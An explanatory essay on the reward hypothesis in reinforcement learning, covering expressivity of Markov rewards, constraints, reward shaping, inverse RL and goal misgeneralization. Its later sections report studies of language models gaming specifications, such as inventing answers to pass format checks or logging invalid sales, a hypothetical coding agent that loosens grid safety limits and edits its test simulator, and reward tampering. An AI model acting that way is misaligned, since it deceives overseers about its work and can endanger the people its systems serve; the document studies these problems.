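The utility of a history is therefore the reward for its first event plus the discounted utility of the rest. Applying the formula to each event in turn produces r₁ + γ₁r₂ + γ₁γ₂r₃ + …, which is the return, with a discount factor that can vary from event to event. The converse also holds, so a Markov reward can express a goal if and only if the goal satisfies all five axioms. Bowling and colleagues have formalised this theorem in the proof checker Lean.

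Because the discount factor can vary, the theorem covers more goals than it may seem to. A discount factor of 1 throughout covers tasks where only the total or the average reward matters, and a factor of 0 can mark the end of a game. A variable discount factor also helps in the traveller example. Suppose the beach has a reward of 1 followed by a discount factor of 1, and the museum has a reward of 2 followed by a discount factor of 0.25. The beach followed by the museum then scores 3, compared with 2 for two days at the beach and 2.5 for two at the museum.

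Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh had already proved a closely related theorem with a simpler fifth axiom, memorylessness, which says that the past never changes how someone ranks possible futures. A diner who prefers curry to fish, for example, prefers it whatever she had as a starter. This axiom gives a reward for each event and a multiplier for everything that follows, but the multiplier can be greater than 1, which makes later rewards count for more. Temporal γ-indifference limits the multiplier to at most 1.

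### Whose goal is it?

An agent often pursues a goal that belongs to someone else. Bowling and colleagues call a goal subjective if it concerns only what the agent observes and does. The agent could then calculate the reward from its latest observation and action. They call a goal objective if it belongs to a designer, who may observe different things and sends the agent a reward.

For example, the manager of the can-collecting robot may care whether it startles visitors. The robot may have no sensor that detects this, but the manager can watch through a camera and lower the reward when this happens. The theorem still holds, but the axioms now apply to the manager's preferences over what the manager observes. A goal can therefore have a Markov reward from the designer's point of view even if the agent could not work out that reward itself.

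### A goal that no Markov reward expresses

In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021), Abel, Dabney and colleagues imagine a designer who knows which policies she would accept and wants a reward function that will lead a learner to adopt one of them. They prove that for some sets of acceptable policies, no Markov reward function works. The same is true of some rankings of policies and some rankings of histories.

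Their main counterexample has two states and two actions, and Alice wants Bob to choose a different action in each state. A weekend can serve as an illustration. The states are Saturday and Sunday, the actions are the beach and the museum, and Alice wants Bob to have some variety, in either order. The reward may depend on the day as well as the activity. Write Sat(b) for the reward for the beach on Saturday, Sun(m) for the museum on Sunday, and so on. The two policies Alice wants have a combined value of

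[Sat(b) + γSun(m)] + [Sat(m) + γSun(b)]

and the two she does not want have a combined value of

[Sat(b) + γSun(b)] + [Sat(m) + γSun(m)]

The values of the two wanted policies add up to the same total as those of the two unwanted ones, because both sums contain the same four terms. If both wanted policies were better than both unwanted ones, their total would be larger, so at least one unwanted policy must be at least as good as one of the wanted ones. For instance, suppose γ is 1 and the rewards are 3 for the beach on Saturday, 2 for the museum on Sunday and 0 otherwise. The beach followed by the museum then has a value of 5, but the reverse order has a value of 0, which is less than the 3 for two days at the beach. The same argument applies to an agent that moves between two states for ever, provided its actions do not affect how often it visits each one.

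As with the traveller, the problem disappears if the state includes what Bob did on Saturday. Alice can then give him a reward of 1 on Sunday for doing something different and 0 for doing the same thing. The two policies she wants have a value of γ, and the other two have a value of 0.

Alice's goal breaks Temporal γ-indifference, which allows an earlier event to weaken a preference but never to reverse it. After a Saturday at the beach, she prefers the museum for Sunday, but after a Saturday at the museum, she prefers the beach. Another of the paper's examples, "always move in the same direction" on a grid, fails when the state contains only the agent's position. It also needs some memory, in this case of the direction the agent has been moving.

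A second kind of counterexample, the "steady state" case, concerns situations that never arise. Suppose Alice wants a guard to stay in the lobby and to have the right plan for a fire on the roof, where he will never go. No reward can favour a guard with a good roof plan over one with a bad plan, because their histories are identical. This goal breaks the assumption that policies matter only through the histories they produce, though it breaks none of the five axioms. If the guard had even a small chance of ending up on the roof, a reward could distinguish the two plans.

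How often a goal is inexpressible depends partly on how strict Alice is. If she wants at least one day at the beach, a reward of 1 per beach day scores every acceptable policy above two days at the museum. But it also scores two beach days above one. If she insists that all acceptable policies score the same, two museum days must get that score too, so no reward can express her goal. Abel and colleagues tested both standards in small environments, typically with four states and three actions, drawing 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each setting. In nearly every setting, some sets were inexpressible, and the share grew as the acceptable policies became less alike.

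They also found an efficient algorithm that works out whether a suitable reward function exists and, if so, produces one. In a small grid world with a goal and a fire, where the agent sometimes slipped sideways, Alice's acceptable policies were very cautious near the fire. A learner with the algorithm's reward function quickly adopted one of these policies, while the usual reward of +1 for the goal and −1 for the fire led to slightly different behaviour. But the algorithm needs to know the environment. Some tasks have a suitable reward function in each of several environments but no single one that works in all of them.

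### Constraints

Designers often want to maximise one thing, such as economic activity, while keeping another, such as the spread of a virus, within a limit. Engineers model this with two reward functions, maximising the expected total of the first while keeping the expected total of the second above a threshold.

Szepesvári uses a two-state example to show why we cannot simply merge the two rewards. The agent starts in the left state with probability 0.75, say, and otherwise in the right state, and only the first step counts. In the right state, it gets 1 on both rewards. In the left state, staying gives 0 on both, while moving gives +1 on the first reward and −1 on the second. The second reward must average at least 0.

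Suppose an agent must maximise its average on one reward while keeping its average on a second reward at or above 0. If it always stays, it averages 0.25 on both. If it always moves, it averages 1 on the first but −0.5 on the second, which breaks the limit. The best policy is to move at random one time in three, which averages 0.5 on the first reward and exactly 0 on the second. If we merge the rewards by adding λ times the second to the first, moving is worth 1 − 0.5λ and staying is worth 0.25 + 0.25λ. The agent then always moves if λ is below 1 and never moves if it is above 1. At λ = 1 every policy is equally good, including the one that breaks the limit. No single reward can make the randomised policy strictly better than both of the others, because its value is an average of theirs.

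The conference version of *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* contains an example that shows which axioms are at fault. An agent chooses left or right twice, and the four possible histories have these totals:

| History | First reward | Second reward |
|---|---|---|
| LL | 1 | −1 |
| LR | 0 | −1 |
| RL | 1 | −1 |
| RR | 0 | 1 |

The goal is to maximise the first reward while keeping the second at 0 or more on average. Option A is an even chance of RL or RR, and the alternative is LL for certain. A averages 0.5 on the first reward and 0 on the second, so it meets the limit. LL gives −1 on the second, which is below the limit, so A is better.

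Suppose a coin toss now replaces each option with RR half the time. The mixture with A averages 0.25 on the first reward and 0.5 on the second, and the mixture with LL averages 0.5 and 0. Both mixtures meet the limit, and the one with LL has more of the first reward, so it is now preferred. This reversal violates independence.

Constraints can violate continuity as well. Let B be an even chance of LR or RR, which averages 0 on both rewards. A is better than B, and B is better than LL, which breaks the limit. Yet no gamble between A and LL is exactly as good as B, because any chance of LL pushes the average below the limit. (The paper uses RR in place of LL here and wrongly describes it as breaking the limit, but the example works with LL.)

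Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh's defence of independence suggests that such goals are irrational. They imagine that the coin has already landed but nobody has looked. If it came up RR, the choice makes no difference. If it did not, the choice is between A and LL, and A is better, so it seems odd to choose LL. A regulator who limits a car maker's average emissions can rationally let a clean car make room for a dirty one, but that average is over cars that really exist. A single history can include the whole fleet, and a reward that keeps track of total emissions can penalise the company for going over the limit. The axioms rule out the narrower practice of letting an outcome that might have happened, but did not, make up for one that did.

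### Penalties on variance

An investor may want high returns but dislike unpredictable ones. One way to formalise this is to take the average return and subtract a penalty for variance, a measure of how widely the results spread around their average. In an example from Bowling and colleagues, an agent first receives a reward of 0 or 1 at random and then chooses a reward of 0 or 1. If it always chooses 1, its total is 1 or 2, with an average of 1.5 and a variance of 0.25. If it always chooses the opposite of what it first received, its total is always 1. With a penalty of three times the variance, the second policy is better, because it scores 1 and the first scores 1.5 − 0.75 = 0.75. The agent can follow the second policy only if it remembers the first reward.

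Bowling and colleagues conclude that the goal violates temporal γ-indifference and that adding memory to the state solves the problem. In *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024) instead say that risk-sensitive goals violate independence. They cite the Allais paradox, a set of gambles in which many people's choices break that axiom.

Both diagnoses are correct, but memory fixes only the first problem. With the same penalty, a certain total of 1 scores 1, while an even chance of 1 or 2 scores 0.75. If we replace each option with a total of 2 half the time, the first mixture scores 0.75 and the second about 1.19, so the preference reverses. With memory, a reward for ending on exactly 1 produces the best policy in the original example. But if the first reward were certain to be 1, choosing 1 again for a certain total of 2 would be best under the variance penalty,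 and that reward function would be wrong. Variance depends on what else could have happened, which can't be determined from a single history.

The defenders have a good case here, because this investor would rather have 1 for certain than a gamble that pays 1 or 2, and never less. A more sensible way to be cautious is to value each total by its square root, so that going from 0 to 1 adds 1 but going from 1 to 2 adds only about 0.41. This satisfies independence, and a reward function can express it if the state includes the running total. A 2025 method by Ávila Pires and colleagues adds a quantity of this kind to the state, and Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, note that the method can handle goals such as keeping a return within a given range.

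### Several objectives

Silver and his co-authors argued that a scalar reward can represent a weighted combination of objectives. Vamplew and colleagues dispute that one number can represent everything an agent cares about, and reply that weighted sums miss some good compromises. Suppose three plans for a taxi service score (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4) for speed and comfort. If speed has weight w and comfort 1 − w, the plans are worth 10w, 10(1 − w) and 4. One of the first two is always worth at least 5, so a weighted sum never ranks the balanced plan first, although many passengers would choose it.

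This is a good argument against weighted sums, but not against scalar rewards in general. A reward equal to the lower of the two scores gives the plans 0, 0 and 4. If speed and comfort build up over a journey, the state must include both running totals. In *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Preferences*, Peng, Tian and Fain (2025) developed a method for such goals and proved that its results are close to the best possible.

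Vamplew and colleagues also argue from biology. Animals have separate drives for food, water, warmth and company, and the importance of each changes with circumstances. Pain, for example, needs attention at once, while hunger can wait for hours. But as *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) points out, having many drives does not in itself defeat the reward hypothesis. A fixed formula can combine them into one number, even if their weights change with circumstances, as long as the state includes those circumstances. The paper argues that the real difficulty comes from drives that set a minimum to be met on average, since these violate independence and continuity just as constraints do. That is true of averages across possible outcomes, but an animal needs enough food in the life it actually lives, and a reward function that depends on its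 reserves can express that need.

Strict priorities are harder to express. Some designers want a machine to put safety first and consider anything else only when two options are equally safe. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) defines this as a preference under which any chance of a disaster makes an option worse than every safe one. This preference violates continuity, because no gamble between a very good outcome and the disaster is exactly as good as a mediocre safe outcome.

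A very large penalty does not have the same effect. If a disaster loses the agent a million points and a shortcut gains it 10, the agent will take the shortcut whenever the risk of disaster is below about one in 100,000. Shakerinava and colleagues prove that the preference requires a reward with two components, where the agent compares the second only if the first is tied. Their work builds on a 1954 theorem by Melvin Hausner, who showed that dropping the continuity axiom while keeping the other three leads to utilities of this form.

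It is less clear whether anyone should want to give safety strict priority. People accept small risks for minor benefits, as when they drive to the shops for milk. A machine that always put safety first would give up any benefit, however large, to reduce the chance of disaster by one in a billion. A designer who finds that excessive accepts continuity, and can give disaster a large penalty instead.

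Using several rewards can also remove the need for a reward that depends on past events. Miura, in *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023), proves that for any set of deterministic policies, some set of Markov rewards can pick it out. For a weekend with both a beach day and a museum day, for example, one reward could count beach days and another museum days, with at least one of each required, and neither reward would have to depend on what happened on Saturday.

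Silver and colleagues argue that maximising a single reward is the general problem, and that tasks with several objectives are special cases of it. Vamplew and colleagues reply that a single reward is the special case, since it is a list of rewards with one entry. The theorem of Bowling and colleagues helps settle this. A single reward with enough memory is as expressive as a list for goals that satisfy the first four axioms, but a list can express more for other goals.

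Keeping objectives separate has practical benefits even when a single reward would do. An agent that gets a single reward of 7 cannot tell whether this was 5 for speed and 2 for comfort or the other way round, so it may have to learn again if its owner starts to care more about comfort. With separate rewards, it can prepare policies for different priorities in advance. Its owner can also see which trade-off led to a bad decision and correct it.

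### Values that cannot be compared

Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan raise a more philosophical problem. Some philosophers hold that certain values, such as justice and mercy, cannot always be compared, even as equally good. Suppose someone cannot decide between a career in law and one in music. If she were indifferent between them, a slightly higher salary in law would make her choose law. Often it does not, which suggests that she was never indifferent. If she neither prefers one career nor is indifferent between them, her preferences violate completeness.

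A reward function assigns a number to a career in law and to a career in music, so it always ranks one above the other or rates them equal. Having to choose between them does not mean that a person prefers the one she picks, since she may have tossed a coin. A stronger defence of reward functions is that they need only respect the comparisons she does make. If she prefers both careers to unemployment, many reward functions agree with her, and she can use any of them. But each one also contains a comparison of law and music that she never endorsed, and an agent trained on it may act on that comparison.

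### How far memory can go

Defenders of the reward hypothesis can reply to cases like these that the goal needs a richer state, or that it is irrational. The first reply always works when a goal breaks only temporal γ-indifference, because the other four axioms guarantee a reward that depends on the whole history, and the state can include that history. A short summary of the history is often enough, such as Saturday's activity or a running total.

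Memory does not help when a goal violates completeness, independence or continuity, because the violation remains even when every outcome is a complete history. Redescribing the outcomes can still make the goal satisfy the axioms, for example by counting "1, when it could have been 2" as different from "1, for certain". But with enough redescription, any behaviour fits some reward function, so the hypothesis no longer rules anything out.

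That leaves the second reply, which is persuasive against a penalty on variance that rejects a gamble with no downside, but much weaker against someone who cannot rank justice and mercy. People's choices often violate the axioms too, but Bowling and colleagues argue that this does not count against the hypothesis, because how people pursue a goal is distinct from the goal itself. Their theorem assumes that goals can be stated rationally, so it cannot show that every goal worth having can be stated that way.

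Abel and Ho suggest treating reward as one language for goals among several. A reward of 7 has meaning only through the preferences that the whole reward function represents, just as a word has meaning only within a language. They list other languages that can express goals a Markov reward cannot, including constraints, strict priorities and temporal logic (a notation for instructions such as "visit the bank before the shop, and never enter the park"). But Markov rewards make computation easier, because an algorithm can work out the value of a state without considering how the agent got there.

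## What does a reward function leave open about behaviour?

If one reward function can express a goal, so can many others. Doubling every reward, for example, doubles the return of every policy, so the best policy stays the best. Other changes can make a reward function look completely different without changing the best policy. A single reward function can also lead to different behaviours, depending on what the agent encountered in training and how it learns.

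### Many rewards with the same best policy

A robot rewarded only for reaching its charging dock may wander for hours before it gets any reward. Engineers therefore often add smaller rewards along the way, which is called reward shaping. Suppose the robot's world has three states: the hall, the corridor, and the dock, where the task ends. From the hall it can stay put or enter the corridor, and from the corridor it can go back or dock. The reward is 10 for docking and 0 for everything else, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. Going straight to the dock is worth 10 from the corridor and 0.9 × 10 = 9 from the hall.

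An engineer might add a bonus of 5 for each move from the hall to the corridor. The direct route from the hall is then worth 5 + 9 = 14. But moving back and forth between the hall and the corridor forever earns the bonus on every second step, which is worth 5/(1 − 0.81), or about 26, so the best policy is now never to dock.

*Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) traces some well-known "bugs" in reward shaping to bonuses of the wrong form. Klassen's 2016 slides about the paper, also titled *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, include the case of an agent that was learning to ride a bicycle and ended up riding in circles.

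The safe form starts from a potential, a number Φ(s) that the engineer assigns to each state, with 0 for any state that ends the task. The added reward for moving from s to s′ is

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Over a run that starts in s₀, the added rewards have a discounted total of

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The γΦ(s₁) in the first bracket cancels the −γΦ(s₁) that comes from the second, and the same happens all the way along, so the sum folds up like a telescope. If the task ends after n steps, the last term is 0 because the final state has a potential of 0. If the task never ends, the last term, γⁿΦ(sₙ), shrinks towards 0 as n grows, provided γ is below 1. Only −Φ(s₀) survives:

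new return = old return − Φ(s₀)

The agent's policy has no influence on where the agent starts, so every policy loses the same amount and their ranking does not change.

Suppose the engineer gives the corridor a potential of 5 and the other two states a potential of 0.

| Move | Original reward | Added reward | New reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hall to corridor | 0 | 0.9 × 5 − 0 = 4.5 | 4.5 |
| Corridor to dock | 10 | 0.9 × 0 − 5 = −5 | 5 |
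| Corridor to hall | 0 | 0.9 × 0 − 5 = −5 | −5 |
| Stay in hall | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The direct route from the hall is worth 4.5 + 0.9 × 5 = 9, as before. A round trip from the hall to the corridor and back is worth 4.5 − 0.9 × 5 = 0, so the robot gains nothing from it. From the corridor, docking is now worth 5 instead of 10, and going back to the hall first is worth 3.1 instead of 8.1, so docking is still better by 1.9.

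With a different choice of potentials, the rewards no longer show that the task is to dock. If the engineer uses the value of each state under the best policy, 9 for the hall and 10 for the corridor, the new rewards are 0 for entering the corridor, 0 for docking, −0.9 for staying in the hall and −1.9 for turning back. This reward function seems only to penalise delay, but the best policy is still to go straight to the dock.

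According to *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, adding a reward that is not potential-based may change the best policy unless the engineer knows more about the environment. If the added reward is potential-based, the choice of potential affects only how the agent learns. Wiewiora, in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, proves that an agent with shaping rewards makes the same updates as an agent without them that has the potential added to its initial value estimates. The potential therefore acts as an initial guess about which states are valuable, which saves time if it is good and can be unlearned if it is bad.

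### Working back from behaviour to reward

Inverse reinforcement learning tries to infer a reward function from behaviour. Researchers hope to use it for tasks that people can demonstrate but cannot easily score, such as driving well. But an observer who sees a robot go straight to its dock cannot tell whether it receives a reward of 10 for docking or a penalty for taking longer to get there. Even a reward of 0 for everything fits this behaviour, because every policy is then equally good.

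In 2000, Ng and Russell published one of the first algorithms for inferring a reward function from observed behaviour. It selects the reward function under which that behaviour beats the alternatives by the widest margin. This excludes the all-zero reward, but a wide margin is no evidence that the demonstrator had the selected reward function.

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) works out exactly how much an observer can learn about a reward function from various kinds of evidence. An observer who knows all the best actions in every state still can't tell how much better they are than the other actions. To build a reward function that fits, the observer can assign any value to each state, then set the rewards so that the best actions achieve that value and all the others fall short by any amount.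 For the robot, turning back in the corridor could be worse than docking by 1.9 or by 1,900.

A demonstrator who makes mistakes can reveal more about the reward function than one who always acts optimally, if the mistakes follow a known rule. In one common model, the probability of choosing an action rises exponentially with its value. Under the model's standard setting, a woman who chooses tea over coffee 73 per cent of the time values tea 1 unit more than coffee, and one who chooses it 88 per cent of the time values it 2 units more. Skalse and colleagues prove that such behaviour determines the reward function except for potential-based shaping and one other freedom, which concerns actions with uncertain results.

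Suppose a shopkeeper sends parcels by a van that is on time nine times out of ten, and her behaviour shows that using the van has an average reward of 8. She might get 10 for a parcel that arrives on time and −10 for a late one, since 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 10 = 8. But the same behaviour also fits a reward of 0 for a parcel that arrives on time and 80 for a late one. The difference doesn't matter in her own town, because both reward functions give the van the same average reward. In a town where the van is late half the time, the first gives it an average reward of 0 and the second gives it 40.

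Skalse and colleagues prove a general version of this. Wherever a new environment works differently from the old one, a reward function that fits all the old evidence can assign any average reward to an action. This is a problem for inverse reinforcement learning, since one reason to learn a reward function instead of copying behaviour is to use it in a new environment. The theorem assumes that the reward may depend on an action's outcome. If it depends only on the state and the action, this particular ambiguity disappears. Evidence from several environments also helps, because the shopkeeper would behave differently in the second town if she wanted late parcels.

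More environments do not help if the observer has no idea how good the demonstrator is at getting what she wants. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, split behaviour into a reward function R and a planner p, which turns the reward function into a policy and contains all the person's skill, biases and blunders:

p(R) = policy

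An observer sees only an agent's policy, and any reward function is consistent with that policy if paired with a suitable planner, which is a method for choosing actions given a reward function. For example, a man who loses at chess may be trying to win and playing badly, or he may be losing on purpose.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring the simplest explanation, as scientists usually do when they face this problem, favours the wrong answers here. They measure the complexity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Some of the simplest explanations by this measure are absurd pairs of a reward function and a planner. In one, the person has a reward of 0 for everything and a planner that produces her actual policy whatever the reward. In another, she has an as-if reward function built from her own policy, like the one described earlier,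 and takes the action with the highest immediate reward. Each pair needs little more than a description of the policy itself, while a sensible account of a person's wishes and weaknesses has to contain more. It takes only a few more characters to reverse both the reward function and the planner in the sensible account, which then describes a person who wants the exact opposite and always fails to get it.

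Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that the argument depends on the programming language, because a contrived language could give the sensible account the shortest description. The conclusion is only that behaviour alone cannot reveal what someone wants, and people rarely rely on it alone. They assume that others are usually trying to get what they want, and they often agree about who is being irrational. Armstrong and Mindermann take this agreement as evidence that humans share such assumptions, and they think a machine would need some of them built in.

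### One reward, several learned behaviours

Training raises a similar problem, because an agent's experience may not distinguish the reward function from a simpler rule that happens to give the same results. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) gave the first experimental demonstrations of this problem, using small networks that learned computer games from screen pixels.

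The best-known example uses CoinRun, a game in which a character starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to a coin. The only reward was 10 for reaching the coin. A program generated a different layout for each level, but during training it always put the coin at the far right, next to a wall. The agents learned to reach it reliably. When the experimenters then moved the coin to random places, the agents still dodged the enemies and jumped the obstacles, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

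The reward function was exactly what the designers wanted. But a reward of 10 for reaching the right-hand end would have produced the same numbers in every training level, so the reward signal did not favour the coin over the end of the level. The network and the learning algorithm determined which goal the agent learned, and "go right" was apparently easier to learn.

Langosco and colleagues also tested whether the agent was heading for the wall. They made the end wall permeable, and in all 114 runs in which the agent reached it, it went straight through and kept going right. The value network, trained with the same reward function, gave its highest estimates just before the wall, and the presence of a coin made no clear difference to them. The training had therefore produced two different rules in the same program, one for moving right and one for valuing positions near the wall, instead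 of a rule about coins.

An agent that ignores the coin may still bump into it. In *CoinRun* (2023), a follow-up study named after the game, an agent trained on 100,000 levels got a randomly placed coin in 59.13 per cent of the test levels, compared with 55.50 per cent for a baseline agent. The small difference could come from the trained agent's skill at staying alive rather than from seeking the coin.

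A little variety in training can be enough to separate the two rules. When Langosco and colleagues put the coin in a random place in 2 per cent of the training levels, agents became much more likely to go for it. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), a separate paper that repeats the experiment, finds that agents trained with the coin anywhere in the last fifth of the level learned to collect it wherever it was. But other tasks can need more variety. In a maze game, Langosco and colleagues trained a mouse to find cheese in the top right corner, then let the cheese appear anywhere in a region around that corner. The mouse kept using location as a guide until the region was quite large.

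Agents can also learn to pursue things other than a position, as two further games show. In one, agents trained to find a yellow line had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line, and they chose the gem 89 per cent of the time. The designers might have preferred either, and the reward function did not specify which. In the other, agents were rewarded for opening chests, each of which used up a key. Keys were scarce in training, so collecting every key was useful. When the experimenters made keys twice as common as chests, the agents went out of their way to collect keys they could never use.

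### When the reward is not what the designer wants

The CoinRun agents scored badly on a good reward function. In specification gaming, an agent scores well on a flawed one. Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026), in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, define it as an action that a model's developers or users did not intend and that gets a high score from an evaluation function. (Whether the model acts this way because it wants the reward is a separate question.)

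One study tested language models in eight settings where they could game the specification. In one, a model had to complete a set of written tasks, but the file for one task was empty and the checking program checked only the answer's format, so a model that made up an answer passed. In another, a model could meet its quarterly sales quota only by logging invalid sales. Every leading model tested gamed the specification at least some of the time in most of the settings.

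To find out whether reinforcement learning contributes to gaming the specification, they compared four pairs of openly available models, before and after training that used rewards to improve reasoning. The later model in each pair gamed the specification 32 to 170 per cent more often. The average increase was 301 per cent in the coding settings and 43 per cent in the others, which makes sense because much of the training consisted of mathematics and code. Some of the increase may reflect ability, since the earlier models sometimes could not get far enough into a task to cheat. Telling a model not to exploit a particular flaw, or letting it give up, reduced the gaming considerably but did not stop it. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, so the rates may differ for current ones.

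Most known cases of specification gaming do little harm, and a designer can usually fix the flaw after seeing it. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, argue that this will change as agents become more capable. They consider a designer whose real preferences are too complex to write down, and an agent that maximises a simpler substitute, or proxy. The proxy scores only outcomes, not the actions that lead to them.

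In their example, a coding agent runs the software of an electricity grid, and its reward depends on having few outages and passing regular simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, which happen when a sensor reading crosses a safety limit. The agent therefore relaxes the limits, and then alters the simulator so that the software still passes. The danger comes from the agent's competence, since an agent that made random changes would be unlikely to do much damage, because nobody would accept its code.

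The formal argument compares two ways of knowing nothing. An agent that acts at random achieves little, good or bad. An agent that is very good at maximising a randomly chosen reward function transforms the world into something that almost certainly has no value to the designer, because most possible outcomes have none. How much does the designer have to tell the agent about her real preferences to avoid the second result? Marklund and colleagues prove, under certain assumptions, that

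bits of information ≥ (1/p) × D

Here D measures how hard it is to distinguish acceptable outcomes from worthless ones, and p is the chance that a capable agent could bring about the most achievable outcome. The factor 1/p appears because the designer does not know in advance which outcomes will be possible. If each acceptable outcome has a one in a million chance of being possible, she needs to describe about a million of them before she can expect one to be possible.

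Suppose, for example, that outcomes score up to 1, the designer needs an average of at least 0.5, and maximising a random reward function gets about 0.001. D is then roughly 4 bits, and if p is one in a million, the designer must supply at least 4 million bits. That is less than a megabyte, but Marklund and colleagues expect the real figures to be far larger. Describing one outcome of the coding agent's work might take terabytes, and the designer might need to describe millions or billions of them.

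The weakest assumption is that the value of one outcome reveals nothing about the value of any other. Human preferences have far more pattern than that, so someone who learns that one blackout is bad can guess that most blackouts are. Marklund and colleagues prove a second theorem in which outcomes fall into groups of equal value, and p becomes the chance that the agent can reach a given group. They doubt that this would help much, but their reasoning assumes that similar outcomes are either all possible or all impossible. If a group is as broad as "the grid works roughly as it does today", a capable agent can nearly always reach some outcome in it, so p is close to 1 and the multiplication by millions disappears. The theorem therefore shows what conditions would make proxies catastrophic, but it remains open how far human preferences meet them.

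According to a further theorem, even a proxy that contains very little information can make a weaker agent more useful than it would be without optimisation, if the agent has to stay close to harmless default behaviour. Developers of language models already do something similar when they penalise a model for moving too far from its earlier behaviour, or stop training early. Marklund and colleagues also suggest that an agent could keep learning about people's preferences as it works, instead of maximising a fixed proxy.

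### Feedback as a message

Designers often try to avoid writing a reward function by letting people reward the agent. But people may not use rewards the way reinforcement learning assumes. Ho, Littman and colleagues, in *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments*, asked 39 people to train virtual dogs to walk along a path to a house and keep out of the garden. After each step, the trainer responded on a scale from a mild electric shock, through scolding and praise, to a few treats.

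If a dog only wanted as much reward as possible, the trainers' feedback would have taught it the wrong thing. It could walk along the path and collect praise, cut back through the garden and accept a scolding, and repeat. With each step scored from −1 to +1, this loop earned an average total of +1.20, and the total was positive for 36 of the 39 trainers. They had made the same mistake as the engineer who gave the robot a reward of 5 for entering the corridor. Most trainers also thought that dogs cared about future rewards, since 92 per cent said that a dog would rather have two scoldings followed by four praises than nothing at all.

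Ho and colleagues conclude that people use praise to tell the learner that an action was correct, and expect the learner to understand it that way. A learner that interpreted the feedback this way would go to the house and stop there. This explanation fits some trainers better than others. About 17 rewarded correct steps and punished wrong ones, but another 17 also rewarded dogs for walking along the path in the wrong direction. Only one gave feedback suited to a reward-maximising dog.

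In a second experiment, 37 people trained a single dog over eight simulated days. They praised correct steps less as the dog improved, which suggests they were tracking what it had already learned. On the last day the dog walked the loop, and 24 of them still gave it a net reward. The average total was +0.67, smaller than before, but a reward-maximising dog would still have had good reason to keep repeating the loop.

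A learner that reads feedback as a message still needs assumptions. It has to know whether "good dog" means "that was the right step" or "the path is a good place to be", and the trainers were divided on this. But it does not treat each "good dog" as something worth collecting for its own sake.

### Giving an agent a different objective on purpose

A designer who can write down exactly what she wants may still get better results by giving the agent a different reward function. In Singh and colleagues' experiment with food and water, agents became fitter when their reward functions penalised thirst, although fitness depended only on eating. Their second experiment is an even clearer example, because the useful reward came long before there was any food to find.

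The agents lived in a grid with two boxes. Once food had appeared, every closed box contained some, but it escaped unless the agent opened the box and ate on the next step. In one version there was no food for the first 10,000 steps of a 20,000-step life, so an agent rewarded only for eating could learn nothing useful in that time. The experimenters searched more than 54,000 reward functions for the one that led to the most eating over a lifetime. The best one gave a hungry agent −0.05 at most steps but only −0.01 when a box was half open, so the agents practised opening boxes for the first half of their lives. When food arrived, they immediately ate at nearly their full rate, while agents rewarded only for eating still had to learn how to get the food.

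These substitutes help because the agents have limits. Sorg, Singh and Lewis, in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, argue that a well-designed reward can make up for an agent's limitations even when it differs from the designer's goal. An agent that knew its world fully and could plan perfectly would not need a substitute, because it would best achieve the designer's goal if given that goal as its reward.

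Dubey, Griffiths and Dayan (2022), in *The pursuit of happiness*, tested whether two familiar sources of human discontent could help in the same way. People get used to what they have, and they compare it with what they would like to have. The simulated agents therefore learned from a weighted sum of three quantities:

f = w₁r + w₂(r − Q) + w₃(r − ρ)

Here r is the task's own reward, Q is the value the agent already expected from its action, and ρ is an aspiration level the designer sets. The experimenters searched for the weights and aspiration level that led agents to collect the most r. In a wide range of environments, agents with these settings learned faster and collected more r than agents that learned from r alone.

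Comparison helps because it encourages exploration. Suppose all of an agent's estimates start at 0, the aspiration level ρ is 0.2, and the agent learns only from r − ρ. If it tries an action and gets no reward, r − ρ is −0.2. With a step size of 0.1, the estimate for that action falls to −0.02, so every untried action now looks better. In a task that never ends, subtracting ρ is equivalent to potential-based shaping with the same potential, ρ/(1 − γ), in every state. With γ at 0.9 the potential is 2, so by Wiewiora's theorem the agent learns exactly as if all its estimates had started 2 higher.

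Dubey and colleagues treat f as a rough measure of an agent's happiness, and report that the more successful agents were less happy, partly because expectations and aspirations were subtracted from their rewards. Discontent did not always help in the simulations. Agents did worse when their aspirations were too high. When many options were nearly alike, agents stayed dissatisfied without collecting any more reward.

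## Does training on reward make an agent pursue reward?

In training, running right always led the CoinRun agents to their reward, so they learned to run right. An agent that understood how its training worked could learn to do whatever it expected to be rewarded, a rule that tracks reward even more closely. This is called reward-seeking. A reward-seeking agent would do what its designers wanted only as long as it believed that doing so earned reward. It might also try reward tampering, which means changing the process that produces the reward, for instance by editing the program that scores its work.

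Some prominent writers on AI risk used to treat it as almost part of the definition of reinforcement learning that a trained agent pursues reward. The AI researcher Alex Turner disputed this in 2022 in *Reward is not the optimization target*, and the debate has since moved from thought experiments to measurements on language models.

### What reward does to an agent

In the policy-gradient formula, reward multiplies the change that training makes to the policy's parameters. The policy takes in observations and outputs actions. The formula doesn't require it to represent reward, and the two-button program, for example, ended up with no representation of reward.

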